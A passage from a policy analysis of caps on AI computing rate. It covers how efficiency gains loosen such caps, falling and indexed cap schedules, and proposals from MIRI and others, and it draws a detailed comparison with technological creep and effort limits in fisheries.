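Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this loop with the number of human researchers and the computation that runs AI researchers both fixed. AI progress helps in two ways. It raises capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the research output per unit of computation on those tasks. More efficiency alone eventually runs into the tasks that only humans can do. More capability alone spreads the same computation over more tasks. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough. For efficiency, the condition is:

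λ × η / β > 1

The factor λ is below 1 when parallel research projects duplicate each other's work. η is the percentage by which efficiency rises when the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The whole ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Tadepalli uses data on recent progress to estimate this ratio at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. It never did so in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

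The fixed computation in this model works much like a performed-operations cap on a developer's AI researchers, and the condition for acceleration doesn't depend on how much computation there is. A lower cap would slow the research at first, but in the model it couldn't prevent the acceleration if the ratios are above 1. But the model leaves out the computation needed for experiments and training, and a shortage for either could stop the loop. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, but they publish different statistics, so it's hard to tell how close they are to either condition.

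### MIRI's answer: restrict the research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from MIRI, proposes to stop efficiency gains by restricting research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to develop. Its notes extend the restrictions to research on inference algorithms. An international body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

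The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a whitelist that would support the ban by limiting developers of permitted but monitored training runs to algorithms that existed before the agreement. If an inspector found a newer algorithm, it would be evidence of illegal research. MIRI calls this a gamble that neither the old algorithms nor any developed in secret are enough to build superintelligence within the permitted computation.

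The agreement gives three reasons for going this far. First, the computation needed to train a given capability falls about threefold per year, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Second, progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual pace. Another such discovery could undermine the limits with little warning. Third, a different approach to AI might need far less computation than current methods.

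Forethought's analysis weakens the first reason. If much of the threefold fall depends on growing budgets, a limit on training already slows it, making a ban on research less necessary. Where budgets keep growing, Forethought expects a ban to fail because large gains are hard to overlook. For example, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

Governments have restricted knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is produced, even if a private company produces it, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. Until 1996 the United States also controlled the export of cryptography as a military technology. To enforce its proposed ban, MIRI would have inspectors interview researchers, track where they work, and work inside high-risk organisations themselves.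 It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to track.

MIRI estimates that far more people know the basics, probably millions or tens of millions. It concedes that privately held know-how is a challenge and that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and that governments may not open classified programmes to rivals. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and expects limits on human researchers to become far less effective once AI can do the research.

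A whitelist wouldn't immediately stop inference efficiency from rising, because it permits every method known on the day the agreement starts, and many operators won't have adopted all of them. They could still switch to 4-bit arithmetic, sparser models or better serving software, so g would stay above 1 until they had adopted the methods already known. MIRI's whitelist applies to training runs. To freeze inference efficiency, inspectors would also have to check the software on every large cluster, including routine updates that make it faster.

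### How far efficiency could go

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could multiply the effect of a given amount of computation by about 10^12. The estimate concerns training and has two steps:

1. A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP while learning over a lifetime. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then still in the future, would take 10^29 FLOP to train and that each of its operations would be as useful as one in the brain. Matching the brain would then save five orders of magnitude.
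2. The brain isn't the limit either, since humans spend little of their time on focused study and evolution searches blindly. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders for this, which gives 9 to 15 in total, with a midpoint of 12.

Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the first step depends heavily on the starting point. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP matched a human, the brain would be only two orders of magnitude ahead. The 12 orders also don't apply directly to a rate cap. If the saving came equally from fewer parameters and fewer training tokens, 12 orders in training would mean only six in operations per token. At a threefold gain per year, operators would achieve those six orders in about 13 years.

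In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 could run an AI system that thinks at human speed and does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that researchers know how to build such a system and have spent about three years refining it. He estimates that signals cross the brain's synapses at most about 10^14 times per second and counts each crossing as one operation, for a total of at most about 10^14 operations per second. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second.

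Memory is a weaker part of the argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on the card. He later raised this to 100 gigabytes because some people have memorised thousands of books. That exceeds the card's 24 gigabytes, but he kept his 75% estimate. His main doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and so use far more computation. In the comments, Jacob Cannell objects that the brain's connections are sparse, while graphics cards are fast only at dense arithmetic. He estimates that a brain model would need about 10^17 FLOP/s on such hardware, or about 100 cards because of limited memory speed.

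Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would eventually allow a million such systems to run at once if Byrnes is right, or a thousand if Cannell's figure of 10^17 FLOP/s is right.

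## Lowering the cap on a schedule

If efficiency gains loosen a fixed cap by a factor of g each year, the cap permits g^t times as much work after t years.

The table shows this growth for three values of g. A value of 1.8 is close to the central estimate for a performed-operations cap, 3 is the central estimate for an installed-capacity cap, and 10 is roughly the rate for a capability that has just appeared.

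| g | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to a tenfold loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.8× | 5.8× | 19× | 3.9 years |
| 3 | 3× | 27× | 243× | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10× | 1,000× | 100,000× | 1 year |

The last column is ln(10) / ln(g). In the earlier example, a cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s completed 15,000 tasks per second. At g = 3, the same cluster could complete 3.6 million per second five years later, a rate that would have required 24 million H100s at the start. The bottom row is unlikely to hold for five years, because the savings slow as a capability gets older.

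### The compensating schedule

To keep the possible work constant, a regulator has to divide the cap by the same factor:

cap(t) = cap(0) / g^t

| g | Yearly cut | Cap after 1 year (FLOP/s) | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 44% | 5.6 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 5.3 × 10^18 |
| 3 | 67% | 3.3 × 10^19 | 3.7 × 10^18 | 4.1 × 10^17 |
| 10 | 90% | 10^19 | 10^17 | 10^15 |

If the regulator divides the cap by g = 3 each year, Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s falls to his reporting level of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, after ln(100) / ln(3) = 4.2 years. This takes 7.8 years at g = 1.8 and two years at g = 10. Miotti's cap would reach his licensing level in the same time, since the gap between them is also a factor of 100. After that, any system large enough to report would be illegal. To keep a range of systems that are legal but must be reported, the regulator would have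 to lower the reporting level too. After five years at g = 3, that level would be about four H100s.

The regulator can spread each year's cut over smaller steps. Cutting the cap by 0.3% every day reduces it to a third over a year, without an operator suddenly losing two thirds of its allowance. Frequent cuts also leave less slack. With one cut a year, the work possible under the cap grows to three times the intended level before each cut, compared with 1.3 times for quarterly cuts.

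The cap can't fall by the same percentage every year indefinitely, though. *A Narrow Path*, Miotti's plan, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Twenty years of cuts at g = 3 would reduce its cap of 10^19 FLOP/s to about 3 × 10^9, too low for even a model with 2 billion active parameters to produce one token per second. Efficiency probably can't improve that much, since Forethought's rough estimate leaves room for only about 13 years of threefold gains. Under an installed-capacity cap, g should fall much earlier, once operators have made most of the possible gains in utilization. Two years of threefold cuts followed by three years of twofold cuts would lower the cap 72-fold, compared with 243-fold for five years of threefold cuts.

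### What a wrong estimate costs

If the schedule uses the wrong value of g, the error compounds:

work(t) = work(0) × (true g / assumed g)^t

If the schedule is based on a 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency but the true gain is 5-fold, the cap still loosens 1.67-fold per year. The table gives the work possible after five years, as a multiple of the starting level.

| Schedule assumes | True g = 1.8 | True g = 3 | True g = 5 |
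|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | 13 | 165 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 1 |

All three values are plausible because estimates of g vary widely. A regulator could also apply the right estimate to the wrong kind of cap. If a performed-operations cap loosens twofold per year but the schedule assumes threefold, the work possible under the cap falls by a third each year, to 13% of its starting level after five years.

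Leaving the cap unchanged until a review also has a drawback, because the cap loosens in the meantime. At g = 3, a review every two years allows ninefold slack before each correction, or almost sixteenfold if the new figure takes another six months to become law.

Cutting the cap too far is easier to undo than cutting it too little, because a regulator can raise the cap again but can't recall a dangerous system built under a loose one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses this reasoning for its training limit, comparing the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. It also acknowledges that too low a limit would sacrifice a great deal of value. Under a rate cap, that loss would begin immediately.

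### Who has proposed a falling limit

Most proposals to lower a computing limit over time concern training. In the March 2023 *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. He wanted governments to lower the ceiling over the following years to compensate for more efficient training, but he didn't say how fast.

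Later that year, in *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed banning training above an initial limit of 10^24 FLOP, which an international body, MAGIC, would be responsible for updating. They recognise in their draft treaty that dangerous systems will need fewer computing resources over time. The treaty requires member states to meet at least once a year to review the limit, but contains no formula for changing it. If training efficiency improves threefold per year, as MIRI estimates, even a limit reviewed yearly would permit three times as much effective compute by its next review.

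Aguirre's plan limits computing speed as well as training. His international agency could change both limits by agreement with the member countries, and the limits would have legal force in those countries. He suggests requiring something like provable safety before raising them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals published since 2023, also notes that training thresholds need periodic revision as algorithms improve.

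MIRI instead allows for some of the progress in its starting limit. It expects one to two years to pass before its agreement takes effect. If training efficiency triples each year, a rate MIRI thinks is too low given newer data, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would then match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time MIRI wrote. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Developers could therefore train models about as good as these two, which MIRI describes as near the frontier. The agreement allows later changes to the limit, but it relies mainly on restricting research to keep further progress from weakening the limit.

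There is also a political reason to start low. A commenter on the post *On the Gladstone Report* argues that governments are very unlikely ever to lower a threshold once they have set it, so they would need to start with one that seems too strict, perhaps low enough to exclude GPT-4. Even then, the commenter expects computing limits to be ineffective in the medium term.

The EU's AI Act already sets a computing threshold that can be changed. Under Article 51, extra duties apply above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The European Commission must amend this figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does this through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

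The Commission could use this power to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, or to raise it as training runs grow if the aim is to single out the most advanced models. A threshold that rises with the state of the art would do the opposite of a scheduled cap, which is meant to fall over time. President Biden's executive order on AI gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar power to update its reporting thresholds, including the FLOP/s threshold for computing clusters, until his successor revoked the order.

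### Training limits and rate limits fall differently

A training limit applies only while a developer is training a model, so lowering it later doesn't affect finished models unless the law says so. MIRI would let people keep using models from before the agreement, even those above 10^24 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty is stricter, because it also prohibits possessing and using systems above the limit. If member states lowered that limit without exempting existing models, a model that was legal when it was trained could become illegal.

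A rate cap applies for as long as a system runs, so each cut affects clusters already in service. An operator who keeps the same model and software can do only a third as much work after a year of cuts at g = 3. To do as much as before, the operator has to adopt new methods as fast as the schedule assumes. The estimate of 3 comes from the most cost-effective models, whereas open models as a group hardly became more efficient on GPQA Diamond. An operator who replaced an old model with a typical new one could therefore still lose about two thirds of its output. Legislators could exempt existing clusters, but the exemption would cover the systems the cap is meant to restrict.

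Lowering a training limit has a different weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways around a training threshold. Developers can use more computation when running a model, distill a larger model into a smaller one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes under 1% of the computation of the original training. A limit that falls threefold per year takes 4.2 years to reach 1% of its starting level. Until then, a developer could legally fine-tune a model whose training had used the full initial allowance, unless the law also counted that original training, as Aguirre's does.

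The two limits also need separate schedules. Training methods that reach a given score with less data reduce the computation needed for training but not the operations per token. Shorter answers and better reuse of stored computation save operations when a model runs but hardly affect the computation needed for pre-training. A regulator who applied MIRI's threefold figure to a rate cap might choose a reasonable number, but only by chance, because the figure measures gains in training efficiency.

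### Schedules, formulas and reviews

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes a fixed figure that regulators update from one that changes according to a rule. The rule can be a timetable or a formula that recalculates the figure from a measurement. These methods differ most in whether the figure still changes when nobody acts.

Under discretionary review, the cap keeps loosening until the regulator decides to lower it. Companies at the limit have much to gain from delay, and they know more than the regulator about how efficient their models are. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set and evaluated, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below them. Governments can also pressure their own regulators, particularly those with little political independence.

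A schedule reverses the default, because the cap tightens unless a legislature or treaty conference changes the law. The companies therefore have to persuade someone to act, and they may succeed, especially if the cuts start to affect popular services. With a formula, they would instead lobby over which test to use and which models to include. A company might also keep an efficient model secret if releasing it would lower everyone's cap, including its own.

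A schedule is the most predictable way to lower the cap. An operator buying chips that will last several years can see from the timetable how many of them a single system may use in the final year. A formula allows a rough forecast, but the result of a review is much harder to predict. If a review fully corrected for two years of progress at g = 3, it would immediately cut the cap to a ninth of its previous level, and an operator with a single system at the cap would have to switch off 89% of its chips.

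A schedule is predictable, but its errors are larger because it can't respond to another discovery on the scale of the transformer, or to a year without progress. A formula responds to whatever its test measures, though with a delay. A review panel can also consider evidence that no formula includes, and Heim and Koessler describe reasons to move thresholds up as well as down. They treat efficiency gains only as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, since society may learn to cope with a capability as it becomes familiar. For a rate cap, that limit depends on the task. On long agentic tasks, g could be far above 3, so cuts based on shorter tests might be much smaller than the limit allows.

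LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* accept that numerical thresholds will probably need updates, but point out that governments manage with imperfect thresholds in every other field. For a rate cap, combining a schedule with reviews seems better than either alone. The cuts would continue by default, and a review every two years could change their size. If the schedule assumed that efficiency tripled each year and it actually rose fivefold, the cap would loosen 2.8-fold before each review, compared with 25-fold with no schedule. Companies could lobby the reviewers, but they could no longer stop the cuts just by delaying a decision, because the cap would keep falling even if a review deadlocked.

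### Wider access and higher performance

Even a perfectly set schedule would let smaller operators catch up, through what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. In their model of training, large investors reach a new capability first, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals and academic researchers. By then, the large investors have usually moved on to better capabilities.

Smaller operators can catch up in running models too. Suppose three operators each run a single system, on hardware rated at 10^20, 10^19 and 10^18 FLOP/s respectively, and never buy more hardware. The table shows how much work they can do at g = 3, with the largest operator's starting level set to 100.

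| Year | Falling cap, in H100s | Large operator | Medium operator | Small operator | Large operator, unchanged cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 900 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 410 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24,300 |

The falling cap cancels the performance effect, the extra work that the large operator would otherwise get from the same hardware, at least where g is 3. It doesn't slow the access effect. After 4.2 years, the small operator can do everything the large one could at the start. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. If that trend continued and the small operator kept replacing its chips for the same money, it would reach the large operator's starting level in a little over three years.

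A schedule therefore limits what any one system can do, while the number of systems at that level keeps growing. The large operator can add to that number too, because the cap applies to each system separately. After five years, its 100,000 H100s would be enough for 243 systems at the cap. Under Aguirre's exact definition, these would have to be independent, since exchanging results would make them count as one. Whether 243 separate systems are less dangerous than one large one depends on the task. They would be much less suited to a joint research project, but a criminal group could use just one of them for fraud or hacking.

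Lower limits do little harm where better performance has no further use. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. An operator with a constant amount of such work needs fewer operations as software improves and may never notice the cap. Lower limits do more harm where operators compete directly, as in financial trading or computer security. There, an operator who secretly exceeds the cap gains an advantage over everyone who complies, and the advantage grows with each cut. By the fifth year, a hidden system on 100,000 H100s could do 243 times as much work as a legal one. The cuts would also have left many chips idle, unless their owners used them for additional systems.

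A falling cap would affect defence against dangerous uses of AI. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a critical period between a large developer's discovery of a capability and its spread to groups with fewer resources. During this period, governments can prepare and the developer can build defensive tools. Pilz and colleagues add that large operators could defend against weaker attackers by running more copies of a model, or faster ones. A falling cap would gradually take this advantage away from any single defensive system.

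Defence doesn't always work, however. In biology, for example, even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. To delay the spread of such capabilities, Heim and Pilz suggest that governments prepare tighter controls on access to computation. A falling rate cap wouldn't do this, because it never restricts operators who stay below it. A regulator would have to add controls on smaller clusters or on who may buy chips. Where defence does work, the regulator could exempt certain systems from the cap. MIRI's agreement already invites exceptions to its training rules for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exemption for cyber defence would be riskier, because a system that is good at finding weaknesses in software can usually exploit them too.

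## Fishing-effort limits as a precedent

For decades, many fisheries regulators have limited fishing effort rather than the catch itself, by restricting the number of boats, their size and engine power, the length of their nets or the days they spend at sea. Like a cap on computing rate, these limits leave people free to get more out of each permitted unit.

PZJA's *Torres Strait Prawn Fishery Data Summary 2024* (2025) describes a simple limit on fishing effort in the waters north of Australia. In 1993, each licence holder received a quota of fishing days based on its past fishing. Boats must now keep a daily logbook and carry a tracking device, so fishing days are easy to count, but a better boat catches more in a day.

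### Catch, effort and technological creep

Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, a paper for the commission that manages tuna in the Indian Ocean, gives the standard equation, which in simple form is:

catch = q × effort × stock

Catchability, q, measures how much one unit of effort catches from a given stock. Technological creep is the growth of q as fishers improve their boats, equipment and knowledge. Under a rate cap, the permitted FLOP/s correspond to effort, and the tasks completed per operation correspond to q. Hoyle compares creep with Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip doubles every one to two years, but doesn't discuss limits on AI. The parallel with a rate cap is an inference from the two formulas.

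The unit of effort determines which improvements count as effort creep. In Hoyle's example, a crew learns to set its net more often each day. This raises catchability (q) if the regulator counts days, but not if the regulator counts sets. Likewise, better utilization of chips loosens a cap on installed capacity but not a cap on operations performed.

Suppose a regulator permits 10,000 fishing days a year, and each day initially yields one tonne. If q grows by 3% a year, after 20 years a day yields 1.8 tonnes from the same stock, and the fleet can catch 18,000 tonnes without breaking any rule. To keep the catch at 10,000 tonnes, the regulator would have to cut the permitted days to about 5,500.

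But the stock may shrink. If it falls by 45% over those 20 years, a day of fishing still yields one tonne, as it did at the start, so a regulator who watches only the catch per day would not notice the decline.

### How fast fishing power grows

Researchers estimate creep in several ways. If they know what equipment each boat had, they can compare the catches of boats with and without a particular item. If they know only the boats' identities, they can measure how much the fleet improves as new boats replace old ones, but this method misses upgrades to existing boats. They can also compare commercial catches with a scientific survey that uses the same methods every year, or with another type of fishing on the same stock.

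Part of the growth comes from crews' skill with the equipment. Hoyle cites a study of Australia's northern prawn fishery in which GPS raised a boat's fishing power by 4%. With a plotter, which displays the boat's course, the gain was 7% in the first year, 9% in the second and 12% in the third, as the crew learned to use it. Operators of AI systems can similarly get more from the same chips as their software improves.

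Eigaard, Marchal and colleagues (2014), in *Technological Development and Fisheries Management*, estimated that catchability grows by an average of 3.2% per year, and noted that regulators often ignore this growth. In 2019, Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed 51 estimates of this growth, most between 2% and 4% per year. Palomares told the University of British Columbia that ten boats gain the fishing power of twenty within a generation.

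Palomares and Pauly also found that longer studies give lower rates:

yearly creep in % = 13.8 × (years studied)^−0.511

This gives a creep rate of 4.3% for a 10-year study and 1.9% for a 50-year study. Researchers tend to publish short studies when an effective new technology arrives, which makes creep look fast. The highest estimates of how fast AI prices fall have the same problem. But Hoyle notes that long studies often leave out upgrades and accumulated knowledge, so their rates are probably too low.

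The table gives estimates for individual fisheries. The prawn rate follows from a sixfold rise in fishing power that Parker, Deng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Revision of the NPF fishing power data series and model*. The other rates come from Hoyle's review. Purse seiners are boats that surround a school of fish with a large net.

| Fishery | Period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Northern prawn fishery, Australia | 1970–2021 | 3.6% |
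| Tuna purse seiners, western and central Pacific | 1993–2010 | 3.8% |
| Tuna purse seiners, waters of the Nauru Agreement countries | 2006–2018 | 3% to 6% |
| Tuna purse seiners, Indian Ocean | 1992–2019 | 2.1% to 3.6% |

The Nauru Agreement countries are Pacific island states that sell access to their waters by the fishing day. At 3% to 6% growth per year, a fishing day at the end of those 12 years was equivalent to 1.4 to 2 days at the start.

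Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, report that published estimates span a wider range, from 2% to 8%. They use 5% in their model of world fisheries because that value best reproduces the historical catch.

### Australia's northern prawn fishery

Regulators have tried several input limits in succession in the northern prawn fishery. Jarrett describes in *Initial Allocation of Unitisation (Boat/Engine Units) as Harvesting Rights* how the government stopped admitting new boats in 1977. It issued 292 licences, although only 145 trawlers had fished there the year before. Owners could also transfer a licence to a larger boat, so the fleet's capacity kept growing.

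In 1984, the government therefore capped capacity itself. It rated each boat in units based on hull volume and engine power and issued 133,269 units in total. An owner who wanted a bigger boat had to buy units from someone else. Jarrett writes that this worked reasonably well at first.

Then shipbuilders found designs that the rating didn't fully capture, so a bigger boat could have the same number of units. Owners changed an engine's injectors and fuel settings after officials had rated it. Engine manufacturers lowered the official maximum rating, which let owners get more power by running the engine faster. Inspectors had no practical way to check any of this at sea. Eventually, new trawlers had more fishing power than most older ones but considerably fewer units.

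The regulator did lower the cap. A buyback scheme funded by industry levies began in 1985 but missed its target. On 1 April 1993, the government cancelled 30.76% of the remaining units without the owners' consent. This left 53,844 units, 60% fewer than in 1984, and the number of active boats fell from 171 to 124 within a year. If fishing power grew at its long-term average of 3.6% per year, a 27% cut would have offset nine years of creep. But the fleet had been too large from the start, and the official units increasingly understated what a boat could catch.

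Jarrett calls the compulsory cut draconian. It caused severe financial hardship, and such cuts often lead to costly lawsuits. Because the rules made owners give up units when they replaced a boat, few built new ones, and the fleet became old and inefficient.

Changing the unit was also difficult because owners could trade their units and banks accepted them as collateral for loans. When the regulator decided to limit nets instead, lawyers advised that it had to distribute the new rights as nearly as possible in proportion to the old ones. An amendment in Australia's Federal Register of Legislation (1999) replaced the hull and engine units with rights to a length of net. AI regulators could avoid this problem by not making computing allowances tradable.

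The new limit applied to the length of the headrope, the rope along the top of the net's mouth. Fishers responded by towing more nets. In 2008, 28% of the fleet towed four nets and the rest towed two. By 2021, 96% towed four. Parker and colleagues estimate that boats with four nets sweep 1.56 times as much seabed as boats with two. Engines also became more powerful now that the regulator no longer limited them. The most powerful had 495 kilowatts in 2008 and 691 in 2022.

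The regulator has partly corrected for the extra nets. According to the Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA), each right allows 9 centimetres of headrope with two ordinary nets but only 8.1 with four. That is a 10% reduction, whereas a 36% reduction would be needed to cancel a 1.56-fold advantage. The comparison is rough, because boats with four nets may also differ in other ways, such as engine power.

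The history of the stock is harder to reconstruct. Regulators were already worried about overfishing when the buyback began. Since then, the fleet has shrunk from over 300 boats at its peak to about 52, and the fishery has regularly made a profit. But profit is a poor guide to how many prawns are left, because better equipment can keep a boat profitable on a smaller stock. Scientists estimating the stock have to adjust the logged fishing effort for the sixfold growth in fishing power, or they would mistake the higher catches of better boats for a sign of more prawns.

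They make this adjustment with a statistical model of daily catches and an annual survey of the boats' gear. Even with so few boats, the information arrives late, so Parker and colleagues describe fitting the model without the latest two years. A two-year delay matters little when fishing power grows by 3.6% a year, but it would matter a great deal for a rate cap.

### Why some fisheries limit the catch instead

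A catch quota limits output, so growth in q doesn't loosen it. A crew that doubles its fishing power fills its quota in half the time. Scherrer and Galbraith give the example of Alaska, where regulators rely mainly on strict quotas. Since the late 1980s, fishing pressure there has stayed near 30% of the level that would give the largest sustainable catch, even though the fleet's technology has improved.

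Quotas have a different weakness. Suppose a quota allows a catch of 10,000 tonnes from a stock of 50,000, or 20%. If the stock halves, the same quota allows 40%. An effort limit would still hold the catch to 20%, because each day at sea would yield half as much. Regulators have to update a quota whenever the stock changes and an effort limit whenever q changes.

This is probably why the northern prawn fishery kept its limits on nets and the length of the season. Jarrett suggests that quotas were unsuitable because regulators have to predict a sustainable catch with some certainty to set them. After heavy monsoon rains in 1974, boats caught over 12,500 tonnes of banana prawns, about three times the estimated long-term yearly yield. Other fisheries still limit effort. For the year from May 2026, Australia's TAF Committee allows New South Wales trawlers at most 487,800 "standardised hull units"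 of effort for prawns.

Quotas can also bring new enforcement problems. If inspectors weigh only what a boat lands, its crew has a reason to throw back cheaper fish, often dead, to save the quota for more valuable ones.

Creep matters under quotas too. Scientists often estimate the stock from catches per unit of effort, and if they overlook creep, they may recommend a quota that is too high. In an assessment of Indian Ocean bigeye tuna, assuming creep of 1% per year lowered the estimated stock from 27% to 17% of its unfished size. Eigaard's *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries* recommends combining limits on inputs and outputs to suit each fishery.

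Creep makes any limit harder to enforce as well. Scherrer and Galbraith model a fleet whose effort responds both to profit and to regulation. In simplified form:

change in effort = e^(−S) × pull of profit + (1 − e^(−S)) × pull toward the legal target

S is the strength of enforcement. At S = 0 only profit matters, and at S = 10 profit has almost no weight. The model sets growth in q at 5% and lowers the effort target every year to offset it exactly. With weak enforcement (S = 3), catches stay high until about 2050 and then collapse, and by 2100 less than 3% of the original fish biomass remains. Effort stays above the target because better technology makes overfishing more profitable. If technology stops improving in 2020, the difference between weak and strong enforcement is small.

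S has no directly measurable counterpart, so the model can't show how strict real enforcement needs to be. But the same incentive would exist under a falling rate cap. Even if the regulator cut the cap at exactly the right rate, an operator's gain from breaking it would grow each year.

### How far the comparison holds

The clearest lesson for AI is that people shift toward whatever the regulator doesn't count. Prawn fishers improved their nets while the government counted hulls and engines, then bought bigger engines once it counted nets. Similarly, an operator under an installed-capacity cap would buy faster memory. Marchal, Andersen and colleagues, in *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality*, found that details regulators don't usually measure, such as crew size and the number of winches, may substantially affect catches. A cap based on rated chip speed would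 also give manufacturers a reason to understate that speed, a close parallel to the engine ratings.

Corrections also came late and in large steps, which would be a much bigger problem for AI because efficiency improves much faster. At 3.2% per year, fishing power takes 22 years to double and 35 years to triple. The prawn regulator took nine years to remove 60% of its units, whereas at g = 3 an AI regulator would have to make a cut of that size in about ten months.

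Hoyle's review suggests that the difference arises because technologies improve faster when they have many parts that people can improve independently. The fastest ones usually depend on software. Hoyle also argues that a constant yearly percentage is a reasonable assumption for long-term creep, which would suit a scheduled cap. This assumption is weaker for AI, because the cost of a given capability seems to fall more slowly as the capability gets older.

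In fishing, depletion also counteracts gains in efficiency. When boats catch too much, the stock shrinks and each day at sea yields less. Hoyle cites an estimate that the world's fleets caught less per unit of engine power and time in 2012 than in 1950, despite new technology. AI systems don't use up a stock of tasks, so nothing in the formula for a rate cap offsets growing efficiency.

Fisheries regulators can also get warning that a stock is shrinking, at least if they have surveys that don't depend on commercial catches. Overfishing usually builds up over several seasons, and some stocks recover once boats fish less. An AI regulator might get no comparable warning before a system did serious harm. Incidents and tests could reveal a dangerous capability, but they don't measure how close the next system is to causing a disaster.

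Switching to output limits would also be harder for AI than for fisheries. Inspectors can weigh fish, but a chatbot's answer, a working program and a scientific discovery have no common unit. A regulator who wanted to limit AI output, or adjust a computing cap according to that output, would first have to choose a test to measure it.

MIRI's proposal to restrict efficiency research also has a historical parallel. Hoyle cites a study of Dutch herring fishing from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, which found that the law prevented almost all technological innovation for more than 300 years. Governments can apparently stop creep in an industry for a long time. But a new kind of boat or net is much easier to notice than a better algorithm, which a developer can use without visibly changing the hardware.

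## Tying the cap to a reference model

A schedule requires an estimate of g before the efficiency gains happen. With an indexed cap, the regulator measures the gains afterwards and adjusts the cap to match. Current estimates vary widely, which is a good reason to measure. For training, Barnett cites yearly falls of 3-fold to 60-fold in the computation needed for a given capability. Over three years, those rates would loosen a fixed cap by a factor of between 27 and 216,000.

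### How an indexed cap would work

The regulator would need four steps:

1. When the cap takes effect, it freezes a reference model and a set of test tasks. It records the model's score and chooses a throughput, meaning a number of completed tasks per second.
2. It finds the lowest computing rate at which the methods of that day reach this score and throughput. This is C(0).
3. At set dates, it repeats the search with the latest models and software, which gives C(t).
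4. It multiplies the original cap by the ratio of the two.

cap(t) = cap(0) × C(t) / C(0)

Suppose the reference model has 100 billion active parameters and is initially the most efficient way to reach its score. It uses 5,000 tokens per completed task, including failed attempts, so each task takes 10^15 operations. At ten tasks per second, C(0) is 10^16 FLOP/s. Later, a model with 50 billion active parameters gets the same score with 2,000 tokens per task. It needs only 2 × 10^14 operations per task, so C(t) is 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The ratio C(t)/C(0) is 0.2, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s becomes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. An operator at the cap can complete 100,000 of these tasks per second both before and after the change.

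The regulator has to measure C in the same unit as the cap. The figures above count operations performed. If utilization also rose from 20% to 40%, the rated speed of the hardware needed for ten tasks per second fell from 5 × 10^16 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A cap on installed capacity would therefore have to fall to 10^19 FLOP/s, half the level of a cap on operations performed.

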